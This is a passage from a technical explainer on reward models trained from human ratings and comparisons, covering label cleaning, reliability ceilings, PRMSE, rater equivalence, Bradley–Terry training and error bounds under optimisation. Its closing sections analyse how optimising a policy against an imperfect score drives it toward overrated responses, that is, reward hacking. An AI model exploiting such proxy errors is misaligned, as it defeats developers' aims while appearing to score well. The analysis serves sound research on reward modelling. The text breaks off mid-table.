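Kreutzer and colleagues still found these weak scores useful for training. They trained the general translation system by reinforcement learning, with the regression network's predictions as the reward, and its BLEU score on the talks rose from 27.0 to 28.1. Using the pairwise network raised it to 27.8, and learning directly from the 800 rated translations, without a network, raised it to 27.5. Rewards from the regression network trained on the eight self-consistent raters also gave 28.1. The team kept the system's sampling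 close to its usual output to avoid translations that the network could not score reliably, and they measured the gain with BLEU, an automatic metric. The gain therefore shows that gentle optimisation against a weak score can work in one setting.

### Whose judgement a cleaned label represents

Kreutzer and colleagues removed raters. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's team clarified the guidelines and removed outlying ratings as well as outlying annotators, which raised the helpfulness kappa from 0.465 to 0.706. Dropping the responses that raters still disagreed on raised it to 0.791.

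Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did the same with comparisons of the paired responses. Annotators chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The raw kappa was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than 2 points. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average choice rounded to zero.

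The team describes the final agreement as strong and as a sign of good reliability, but selecting the three most similar choices raises kappa even when the ratings contain no information. If five annotators ignored the responses and chose −1 or 1 by coin toss, at least three would always choose the same number, so the three most similar choices would be identical and their kappa would be 1. NVIDIA's annotators did not choose at random, and many pairs had fewer than five annotators, but the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 is still partly due to the selection. The two figures are not enough to tell how much.

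If five people rate a response 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the cleaned label is the average of the closest three ratings, 0.67, while the average of all five is 2. A model trained on the cleaned label learns that the response is bad, although two of the five people gave it the top score. The cleaned label is better if those two had not read the response, but it represents only the majority if they wanted a different kind of answer. Wang and colleagues accept that differences between annotators can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and Zhang and colleagues found that most of the HelpSteer2 disagreements they examined had causes other than error.

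Cleaning also removes some of the more disputed responses. The held-out data went through the same filter as the training data, so a model's error on it measures how well the model predicts agreed judgements on less disputed responses. To measure how well it predicts ordinary raters, developers need unfiltered ratings, ideally from people whose earlier ratings were not used in the cleaning.

### The ceiling on correlation

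Unselected ratings make it possible to work out how well any model could do. Write a rating as R = T + e, where T is the conditional mean, which test theorists call the true score, and e is the rater noise. The reliability is then

ρ = Var(T) / Var(R)

If the raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, two raters' scores have only T in common, so the correlation between them is also ρ. A model's prediction M can depend on the response, and so on T, but it holds no information about e. The covariance of M with R is therefore the same as its covariance with T, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

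corr(M, R) = corr(M, T) × √ρ ≤ √ρ

With a reliability of 0.6, the correlation between a model and a single rating cannot exceed 0.77. A second rater's correlation with the same rating is only 0.6, because the second rater's ratings are noisy too. A model can therefore agree with each person better than people agree with each other, so matching human agreement is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

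Averaging several raters removes some of the noise. The reliability of an average of k raters is

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters is ρ = 0.6, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.82, and the square root of that is 0.90. So the same model may have a correlation of 0.77 in a paper that uses single ratings and 0.90 in a paper that averages three.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) adds a second reference point for systems meant to replace one human marker. A model as noisy as one person has an expected correlation of √(ρ × ρ_Y) with the target, where ρ is the reliability of one rater and ρ_Y is the reliability of the target. When the target is the average of three raters, this correlation is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90. Models that score between the two agree with the target better than one human marker would, but could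 still improve.

The ceiling also applies to quadratic-weighted kappa, since kappa never exceeds the correlation. A model with the lowest possible squared error falls slightly short of the ceiling on kappa because its predictions vary less than the ratings do. If the ratings have a variance of 1 and T has a variance of 0.6, predicting T exactly gives a kappa of 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. Spreading the predictions further from their average would raise kappa to 0.77 but increase the squared error, so tuning a model for kappa leaves its scores uncalibrated.

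Many essay-scoring studies treat a kappa of 0.70 as acceptable, but a fixed pass mark doesn't account for how far raters agree. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.45, the ceiling for any model is 0.67, so even a perfect model would fall short of 0.70.

The formula can also be rearranged to estimate how well a model follows the average rater. In *M-GATE*, the average correlation was about 0.71 between two human annotators and about 0.65 between a language-model judge and a human annotator. Taking 0.71 as the reliability gives a ceiling of 0.84, which is also a single annotator's estimated correlation with the average human score. The same correlation for a single model judge is roughly 0.65 / 0.84 = 0.77.

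These limits all assume that the model predicts the same score for a response whoever the rater is. Some of the disagreement between raters comes from consistent differences between them, which a model can learn if it is given the rater's identity. If the alphas for Kreutzer and colleagues' raw five-point ratings are taken as reliabilities, the ceiling is √0.23, or 0.48, for predicting an unknown student's rating and √0.40, or 0.63, for predicting a particular student's rating.

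### Measuring error against the true score

A correlation does not show whether scores are at the right level, and squared error does. The usual summary is R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the model explains, but rater noise lowers it just as it lowers a correlation. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, replaces the ratings with the true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

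Nobody observes T, but the formula needs only two averages. By the decomposition in the previous section, the squared error against ratings is the model error plus the rater variance, and the variance of the ratings is the variance of T plus the same rater variance. Subtracting the rater variance from both gives the two numbers. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.0, the noise has a variance of 0.4 and the model's MSE is 0.55:

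naive R² = 1 − 0.55 / 1.0 = 0.45

PRMSE = 1 − (0.55 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.75

The model explains three-quarters of the variance that any model could explain, although the naive figure is below one half. If every response had two ratings and developers compared the model with the average of the two, the noise variance would fall to 0.2, the MSE to 0.35 and the variance of the target to 0.8. The naive figure would rise to 0.56, but PRMSE would still be 0.75. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024) points out that PRMSE is a share of the variance in true scores, whereas reliability is a share of the variance in observed scores.

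The noise variance is estimated from responses that two people scored independently. It is the average of half the squared difference between the two scores, so a response with a 3 and a 4 contributes 0.5. Only some responses need two scores.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested the correction, PRMSE, on 10,000 simulated essays with known true scores. They also simulated 200 raters in four groups of different reliability, and a scoring system whose true R² was 0.80. Measured against the average of two raters, the system's R² ranged from 0.43 with the least reliable group to 0.71 with the most reliable, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. When they evaluated different systems against different groups of raters, PRMSE ranked the systems correctly, whereas the ordinary measures often did not, and neither did the common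 practice of subtracting machine–human agreement from human–human agreement.

Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two scores each, or about 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 responses and noisy raters, some estimates came out around 1.6, although a share of variance cannot exceed 1. The method assumes that rater errors average to zero and do not depend on the response or its true score. Real raters probably disagree more about some responses than others, a case Loukina and colleagues left to future work.

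A more serious problem is that the model's errors may be related to the raters' errors. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, illustrate this with yes-or-no labels that are correct 90% of the time. A classifier that is always right will match 90% of those labels. So will a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the raters' mistakes and errs on another 10% of the items. Correcting for rater noise cannot distinguish between the two. A regression model trained on people's ratings is likely to share their mistakes, so if the goal is to predict the correct answer, the model will look better than it is. If the goal is to predict the average rater, mistakes that most raters make are part of T, and the correction works as intended.

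In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four language models graded 822 pupils' answers from Massachusetts state tests, following written instructions and the official scoring guides. PRMSE ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 in mathematics, 0.73 to 0.86 in science and 0.20 to 0.94 in English. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.95 in mathematics but 0.23 for written expression. Each model's result for a subject rests on between 110 and 310 answers, well below the sample that Loukina and colleagues advise, so small differences between models mean little. Some of the team work for a company that sells grading software. Casabianca et al. note in *PRMSE for Automated Scores* that there is no agreed pass mark for PRMSE.

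### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick and colleagues propose measuring a model by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of raters whose combined judgement does as well as the model. This unit is more practical for a manager who has to decide between a model and a panel of people, to whom a PRMSE of 0.75 means little.

In the worked example, the model's squared error against the true score was 0.15. The plain average of k raters has an error of 0.4 / k, which is 0.2 for two raters and 0.13 for three. Pulling the two-rater average a quarter of the way towards the overall mean, by the same compromise formula that applied to the legal letters, reduces its error to exactly 0.15. The model is therefore worth two raters. Comparing it with plain averages would overstate its worth, at about 2.7 raters.

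Resnick and colleagues hold out one rater, combine the ratings of k others and score the combination against the held-out rating. Repeating this for different raters and values of k gives a power curve of score against panel size. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's own score against the same held-out raters. On a Wikipedia data set, a classifier for personal attacks had a rater equivalence of 7.63 after calibration and 4.24 before. A classifier for the credibility of news events was equivalent to 0.48 raters, less than one person. For pairs of pictures from Reddit, picking the one with more votes was equivalent to 2.39 raters when the panel's ratings were combined in the best way, and 11.41 when the raters' votes were just counted.

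When a question has no objectively correct answer, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set offensive. A classifier that always answers "offensive" agrees with 60% of people, but its agreement with a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. The choice matters less with squared error, because scoring against a panel's mean instead of single raters lowers every model's error by the same amount.

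Comparisons with individual raters can also mislead when a rater's own score counts towards the reference score. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, automated scorers outperformed individual human raters. How well the raters appeared to do depended on how much each had contributed to the reference score, which was typically 50% in one set of essays and at most 10% in another. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, a rater's correlation with the average of two scores is 0.89 when one of them is the rater's own and 0.67 when neither is.

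*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a test that leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model or the omitted annotator better represents the others. The model passes if it has the advantage over at least half of the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to data without shared annotators. On 20 data sets, its result changed by at most 0.05 between 200 and 300 items. These tests require few resources, but a pass shows only that a model can replace one annotator.

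Recent estimates of how many human raters a language-model judge is equivalent to are mostly in the low single digits. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge was equivalent to about two raters, and its scores were closer to the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 participants. Adding more people to a panel improved the panel substantially, while averaging several language-model judges helped only a little.

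Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured the same effect on a larger panel. On three language-inference tasks, 32 judges together predicted the distribution of human answers as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of judges would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people, because language models tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove. Under a different statistical criterion, the same 32 judges were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people, so a rater equivalence means little unless the criterion is stated. High agreement among judges also does not guarantee close agreement with people. The judges in *M-GATE* agreed with each other more than the annotators did (alpha of 0.82 against 0.69), but their scores followed an individual person's scores less closely than other people's scores did.

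*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimated the reliability of a student's average essay score over two tasks and two raters at 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters. The AI raters differed less in overall severity but varied more in how they scored particular students. Later models may do better.

The comparison also depends on which people the model would replace. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models and online crowd workers recoded texts that researchers had coded for 14 published papers. The average alpha with the original coders was 0.33 for the language models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models agreed with them more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers. The sample contained more disputed texts than usual, which lowers both figures.

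## Matching scores, matching rankings, and learning from comparisons

A model can predict human ratings closely and still score the worse of two answers higher every time. Another model can rank the answers to each question correctly even though its scores can't be meaningfully compared across questions. Which error matters more depends on how developers use the scores.

### Kinds of agreement

Suppose raters score two answers to a cooking question and two answers to a tax question, and three models predict the ratings. The numbers are invented.

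| | Human rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, answer 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 14 | 2 |
| Cooking, answer 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 13 | 1 |
| Tax, answer 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 12 | 4 |
| Tax, answer 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 11 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.36 | 100 | 4 |
| Correlation with the ratings | | 0.85 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Questions with the answers in the right order | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
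| Average human rating of the two top-scored answers | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Model A has by far the lowest squared error. Its correlation with the ratings is high, but only because it scores the cooking answers above the tax answers. Within each question, it scores the worse answer higher. Model B adds 10 to every rating, so its correlation and rankings are perfect but its squared error is very large. Model C subtracts 2 from the cooking ratings and adds 2 to the tax ratings. It ranks the answers to each question correctly but gives its two highest scores to the two worst answers.

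Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it needs only the right order within each prompt. Models B and C would always pick the better answer, and model A never would. When developers compare two AI systems on the same prompts, an amount added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out, so model C's errors would not affect that comparison either.

Filtering a data set is more demanding. A developer who keeps the top 30% of responses to thousands of prompts is comparing answers to different questions, so the scores have to be comparable across prompts, and model C's are not. A fixed cut-off also requires scores at the right level. If the developer keeps everything above 2.5, model A keeps the two cooking answers, as the human ratings would, but model B keeps all four answers. In real data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30% of the responses to half of the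 HelpSteer prompts. For five of six reward models, the same cut-offs kept 46 to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, although the average human rating for helpfulness was nearly the same in both data sets. Estimating the average human rating requires calibrated scores.

In reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores does not change which policy is best, because the policy cannot change the prompt. It does make the training signal noisier unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each response's score with the scores of the other three, so the added amount cancelled. The size of the gaps between scores does affect which policy is best, because the algorithm weighs gains in score against a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving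 that penalty.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that measures the size of these gaps, which benchmarks that count correct rankings do not. The test uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". If a model gives "red" a score of 3, "green" a 1 and the wrong answer "brown" a 0.5, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Reinforcement learning on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red". The test therefore checks that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and that the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

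Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated closely with its results in best-of-n selection. Accuracy predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably, because these could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model.

### Errors within a prompt and in its average

The squared error of a fitted model combines the errors that affect ranking with errors that do not. For n responses to one prompt, let e_j be the model's score for response j minus its human rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. Then

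(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

The within-prompt part, (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)², measures the model's error on the differences between responses. The other part, ē², is the squared gap between the model's average score for the prompt and the average rating. In the invented example, model A's error of 0.36 is entirely within prompts, while the errors of models B (100) and C (4) are entirely in the averages.

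Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test what each part contributes in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer ratings for 5,239 prompts, each with four responses. One version of the training used the full squared error, and another dropped the ē² term. A control version kept the term but shuffled the average ratings, so that each prompt's target was another prompt's average. All three versions started from the same model, saw the examples in the same order and trained for the same number of steps. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

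They then had each model score 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts and looked up the human ratings of the top-scoring 30%. Pair accuracy is how often the model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt that have different ratings.

| Training | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Average rating of selected responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B | Average rating of selected responses, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
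| Full squared error | 0.753 | 3.35 | 0.734 | 3.30 |
| Shuffled averages | 0.747 | 3.23 | 0.737 | 3.18 |
| No term for the average | 0.761 | 3.23 | 0.742 | 3.20 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, dropping the term gave slightly better pair accuracy (0.761 against 0.753), but the selected responses had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Random selection would have averaged 2.85, so dropping the term lost about a quarter of the full squared error's gain. The selected responses were worse in all five runs, and also at the smaller size.

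The extra term seems to reduce ranking accuracy on some data but not on others. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same models on pairs from HelpSteer2. The 1.7B model with the full squared error had the best selected set and the best pair accuracy, at 0.681 compared with 0.650 for the version without the term.

A related test adjusted the models' scores without changing the models. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve extra responses with two small language models. They subtracted a reward model's average score for these responses from its scores for the prompt's four rated responses. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt. A plausible reason to try it is that a model's average score for a prompt may have little to do with quality. On HelpSteer2, 34 to 64% of the variation in the six tested reward models' scores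 was between prompts, while the human ratings varied almost entirely within prompts.

On HelpSteer, where about a quarter of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts, the subtraction made selection worse. The average rating of the top 30% had been 3.20 to 3.33 across the six reward models, compared with 2.83 for random selection, and it fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses. The new ones averaged 2.65 to 2.92, and those they replaced averaged 3.15 to 3.31. The subtracted average scores had therefore carried information about which prompts had good answers. In a test on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

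It is less clear that better selection leads to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a language model on data filtered with the original scores and, separately, on data filtered with the adjusted scores. The two filters kept quite different responses, but neither of two language-model judges favoured one resulting policy over the other. Both policies won only about half of their comparisons with the model before this training, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

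### The Bradley–Terry loss

Human comparisons leave out the average level of a prompt's scores altogether. When a person chooses response y_c over response y_r, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, y) is the model's score. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the person's choice. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31.

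Now add any amount c(x) to every score for prompt x. The difference between the scores becomes

[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

so the loss is unchanged. If raters chose the higher-rated answer to each question in the invented example, the gap between the two scores would be 1 for models B and C, just as it is for the ratings themselves, so all three would have a loss of 0.31 on each pair. Model A would have a loss of 0.80. Squared error does depend on c(x), because the error in the prompt's average becomes ē + c(x), and training pushes it towards zero.

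A Bradley–Terry gap also has a different meaning from a gap between ratings, because it measures how predictable people's choice is. If three people in four choose the first response, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If nearly everyone chooses the first response because the second has a single spelling mistake, the best-fitting gap is large, although the two responses might get almost the same rating.

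Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the two losses on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, tuning the settings of each with the same number of trials. The 1.7B regression model did better by 0.016 rating points when picking the best of four responses to each prompt, a difference well within the range of chance. It did better by 0.180 points when picking the top 30% across prompts.

However, models trained only on comparisons can still be useful across prompts. Three of the six reward models in the subtraction test were trained this way, and their top 30% of responses averaged at least 3.20. Such a model has no target for a prompt's average score, but it scores every prompt with the same parameters. If it has learned to score clear, correct answers highly for some prompts, it will presumably do so for others. Training doesn't guarantee this, so developers who plan to filter across prompts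 need to test for it.

### The same responses, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's team tested regression and Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and responses, which its annotators had both rated and compared. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1 Instruct. The team also tried two versions of the Bradley–Terry loss that use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

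margin: −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

scaled: −m log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The margin version pushes the gap to exceed m. The scaled version is equivalent to showing the model a strong preference two or three times.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
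| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Scaled, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 |

With about 3,000 pairs in the benchmark, chance can move a score near 93 by roughly half a point, so the best regression and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch were effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences. The underlying language model mattered more, as regression on the five ratings had scored only 88.8 with the older Llama 3 model.

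The team trained the best model first as the helpfulness regression, then on the comparisons with the scaled loss. Finally, they moved its parameters further along the line from the regression model to the comparison-trained one. They tried a range of distances and kept the best, so some of the 0.4 points gained in this step may be luck.

The combination may have helped because a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. Some of these preferences may not reflect a difference in quality, because the annotators could not declare a tie and the guidelines told them to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. The comparisons seldom contradicted the ratings. In the 6,667 pairs that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, the preferred response had the higher rating in 5,494 cases,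 the same rating in 1,052 and the lower rating in 121. However, the same people gave the ratings and preferences in one sitting, which makes agreement more likely.

RewardBench only tests rankings within a prompt, so it cannot show whether regression makes scores more comparable across prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data, partly because the models' scores stay on the scale of the ratings. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning because these were the most accurate, although the best one gave RewardBench responses scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7.

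Newer models soon overtook the 2024 models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry models trained on tens of millions of comparisons and no numerical ratings. People checked a relatively small set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the checked pairs as examples, and an automatic filter decided which of the remaining pairs to keep. The best resulting model has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as NVIDIA's. The table gives both models' accuracy in per cent.

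| Benchmark | NVIDIA, 70B (2024) | Skywork, 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Human choices between answers | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench, all cases | 72.2 | 96.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 47.8 | 93.5 |

NVIDIA's model scored below chance on the hard cases of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer is longer and more elaborately formatted than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) reproduces a comparison on RM-Bench in which the Skywork model still has the highest score.

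The Skywork results show that comparisons can be enough for ranking if there are very many of them and they are well chosen. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. These results do not settle which kind of training is best for choosing responses across prompts. In the test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the top 30% chosen by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 3.27, while the top 30% chosen by ArmoRM, an older model trained on numerical ratings, averaged 3.33, although ArmoRM's RewardBench 2 score is about 12 points lower. ArmoRM had an advantage because its training data included other HelpSteer ratings.

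### From squared error to pairwise error

Low squared error does limit how wrong a model can be about comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give a short proof. Let g be the true score of a response, r the model's score and e = r − g the model's error. The proof assumes that people choose between responses A and B as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so that the true probability of choosing A is P* = σ(g_A − g_B). The model's prediction is P = σ(r_A − r_B). The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so

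|P − P*| ≤ ¼ |e_A − e_B|

The average of an absolute value is never more than the square root of the average square. Averaging over pairs therefore gives

E|P − P*| ≤ ¼ √(E[e_A²] + E[e_B²] − 2 E[e_A e_B])

If the product e_A e_B averages zero or more, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the same for both positions in the pair, the right-hand side is at most ¼ √(2 × MSE). For an MSE of 0.36, the average error in the predicted probability is then at most 0.21.

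Zhang and colleagues do not state the condition on e_A e_B, and model A in the invented example does not meet it, because its two errors for each question are −0.6 and 0.6. The true probability that people prefer the better answer is σ(1), or 0.73, but model A predicts σ(−0.2), or 0.45. The error of 0.28 is above the supposed limit of 0.21. Without the condition, the limit is half the root mean squared error. That limit is 0.30 here, and the error is below it.

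Splitting the squared error gives a sharper limit. For a pair of responses to one prompt, the within-prompt part of the squared error, W, is (e_A − e_B)² / 4, so the error in the predicted probability is at most ½ √W, whatever the error in the prompt's average. Model C's MSE of 4 gives a limit of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. But its within-prompt error is zero, so its predicted probabilities are exactly right.

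The limit also depends on how much one rating point counts. The proof assumes that a one-point advantage leads 73% of people to choose the higher-rated response. In the HelpSteer2 pairs with unequal ratings, the preferred response had the higher rating 98% of the time. Individual choices would be noisier than these cleaned and averaged labels, but one rating point probably counts for more than the proof assumes. If a one-point advantage leads 95% of people to choose the higher-rated response, the scores in the proof and the limit must both be multiplied by about 3. An MSE of 0.36 then allows an average error of up to 0.9, which is almost no restriction. The limit applies only to pairs drawn from the kinds of response on which developers measured the squared error.

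### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Zhang and colleagues use the result to argue for training on both kinds of data at once. Their language model has two output layers, one fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other to numerical ratings with squared error. Because both kinds of data help to determine the parameters that the two outputs share, the estimates of those parameters vary less from one training sample to another, and both outputs should have a lower squared error. By the proof above, this also tightens the limit on pairwise error.

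The argument assumes plenty of data, no systematic error, and ratings that tend to rise with people's overall preferences. Its weak point is the assumption that one setting of the shared parameters suits both tasks. If the people who compare responses care about different things from the people who rate them, the comparisons could bias the rating predictions, and a smaller variance would not correct this.

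Joint training usually helped. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, on 40,000 comparisons and about 20,000 HelpSteer2 ratings. The output fitted to ratings scored 79.9 on RewardBench and 64.4 on RM-Bench, compared with 66.0 and 52.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. The output fitted to comparisons scored 77.8 on RewardBench, compared with 68.5 for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The joint model had more data than either of the others, so these gains do not show that adding ratings helps more than adding an equal number of comparisons. In a more controlled test on a smaller model, the comparisons were derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings, so joint training used no additional human data. It raised the RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8, but both scores are close to chance.

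Developers have also begun to ask one model for both kinds of judgement. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scores two responses for helpfulness and chooses the better one. In reinforcement learning, the judge earns 4 points for choosing the right response and loses 0.5 if its scores and its choice disagree.

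## Why a small average error can fail once the scores are optimised

Mean squared error is an average over the responses that people rated, but an optimised policy produces different ones. Suppose a model predicts the ratings of 990 out of 1,000 responses exactly and scores the other ten 3 points too high. Its mean squared error is 0.09, so its root mean squared error (RMSE) is 0.3. If reinforcement learning then shifts the policy until it produces only responses like those ten, the average error is 3 points. Training favours such a shift because it makes high-scoring responses more probable, and an overestimate raises a response's score.

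### How far the error can grow

A short derivation limits the damage. Let p be the probability of a response in the rated distribution and q its probability under the new policy, with the same mix of prompts. Let e be the model's score minus the conditional mean rating. The average size of the error under the new policy is then

E_q|e| = E_p[(q/p) · |e|]

The weight q/p is the number of times more probable the response has become. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never more than the product of the two root mean squares, so

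E_q|e| ≤ √E_p[e²] · √E_p[(q/p)²] = RMSE × √(1 + χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far q has moved from p:

χ² = E_p[(q/p − 1)²] = E_p[(q/p)²] − 1

χ² is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the opening example, 1% of the responses have become 100 times as probable and the rest have disappeared. The average of (q/p)² is therefore 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the error can be up to √100 = 10 times the RMSE, or 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, which is the error that occurred. If the new policy produces responses that could not appear in the rated distribution, χ² is infinite and the RMSE puts no limit on the error.

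Developers of AI assistants more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the same ratio:

KL = E_q[log(q/p)]

KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it rises little when a very rare response becomes merely uncommon. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred. KL is then about 0.08, but χ² is about 100, so the average error could be ten times the RMSE. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a limit that uses KL instead. If all the model's errors lie within a range of width M, the average error changes by at most M × √(KL/2). This limit depends on the largest errors the model could make, so lowering the RMSE does not tighten it.

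A policy that moves further from its starting point does not necessarily have a larger average error. In an example from Wahi, three responses are equally probable at the start and equally worthless, but one is scored 1 and the others 0. A policy that puts 70% of its probability on a correctly scored response and 15% on each of the others has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting policy, and its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that gives the overrated response a 40% chance has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but its average error rises to 0.40.

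### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a response can win only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of winning, q, is at most n times its probability on a single draw, p. The ratio q/p is therefore at most n, and so is its average over the winners. That average equals E_p[(q/p)²], which means that the average error of the selected responses is at most √n times the RMSE. With an RMSE of 0.5 and n = 16, the limit is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, half the length of a scale from 0 to 4. For Google's translation team, which kept the best of 128 translations, the factor would be at most 11.3. Both figures assume that the draws come from the same distribution as the rated responses. If developers draw from a newer policy, the error may have grown before any selection.

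This limit is a worst case. A more exact calculation lowers the factor to n / √(2n − 1), or 2.87 for n = 16, which gives a limit of 1.4 points. The model would reach this lower limit only if it made nearly all its errors on the highest-scoring responses. About 80% of responses would have errors below 0.1, and the very top ones would score 2.8 points too high.

In a more ordinary case, the true ratings of a prompt's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors follow an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.0 points above the average response, and its true rating is about 1.6 points above. Its score is 0.4 points too high, but the response is still much better than average.

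### A strong correlation with the wrong maximum

Rare errors in a score can still ruin the result of optimising it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses. Developers want a high-quality response, but they optimise a proxy score.

| Response | Probability | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
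| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the poor response has far more of that feature than the other two. The proxy's correlation with quality is 0.88 under this policy because the policy rarely produces the poor response, but the proxy still gives that response, the worst of the three, the highest score.

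Wahi uses an exact formula for the probability that best-of-n selection picks a given response. If F is the total probability of that response and all lower-scoring ones, and G is the total probability of the lower-scoring ones alone, this probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ. For the poor response, F is 1 and G is 0.98, so the probability is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance that the poor response wins | Average proxy score | Average quality |
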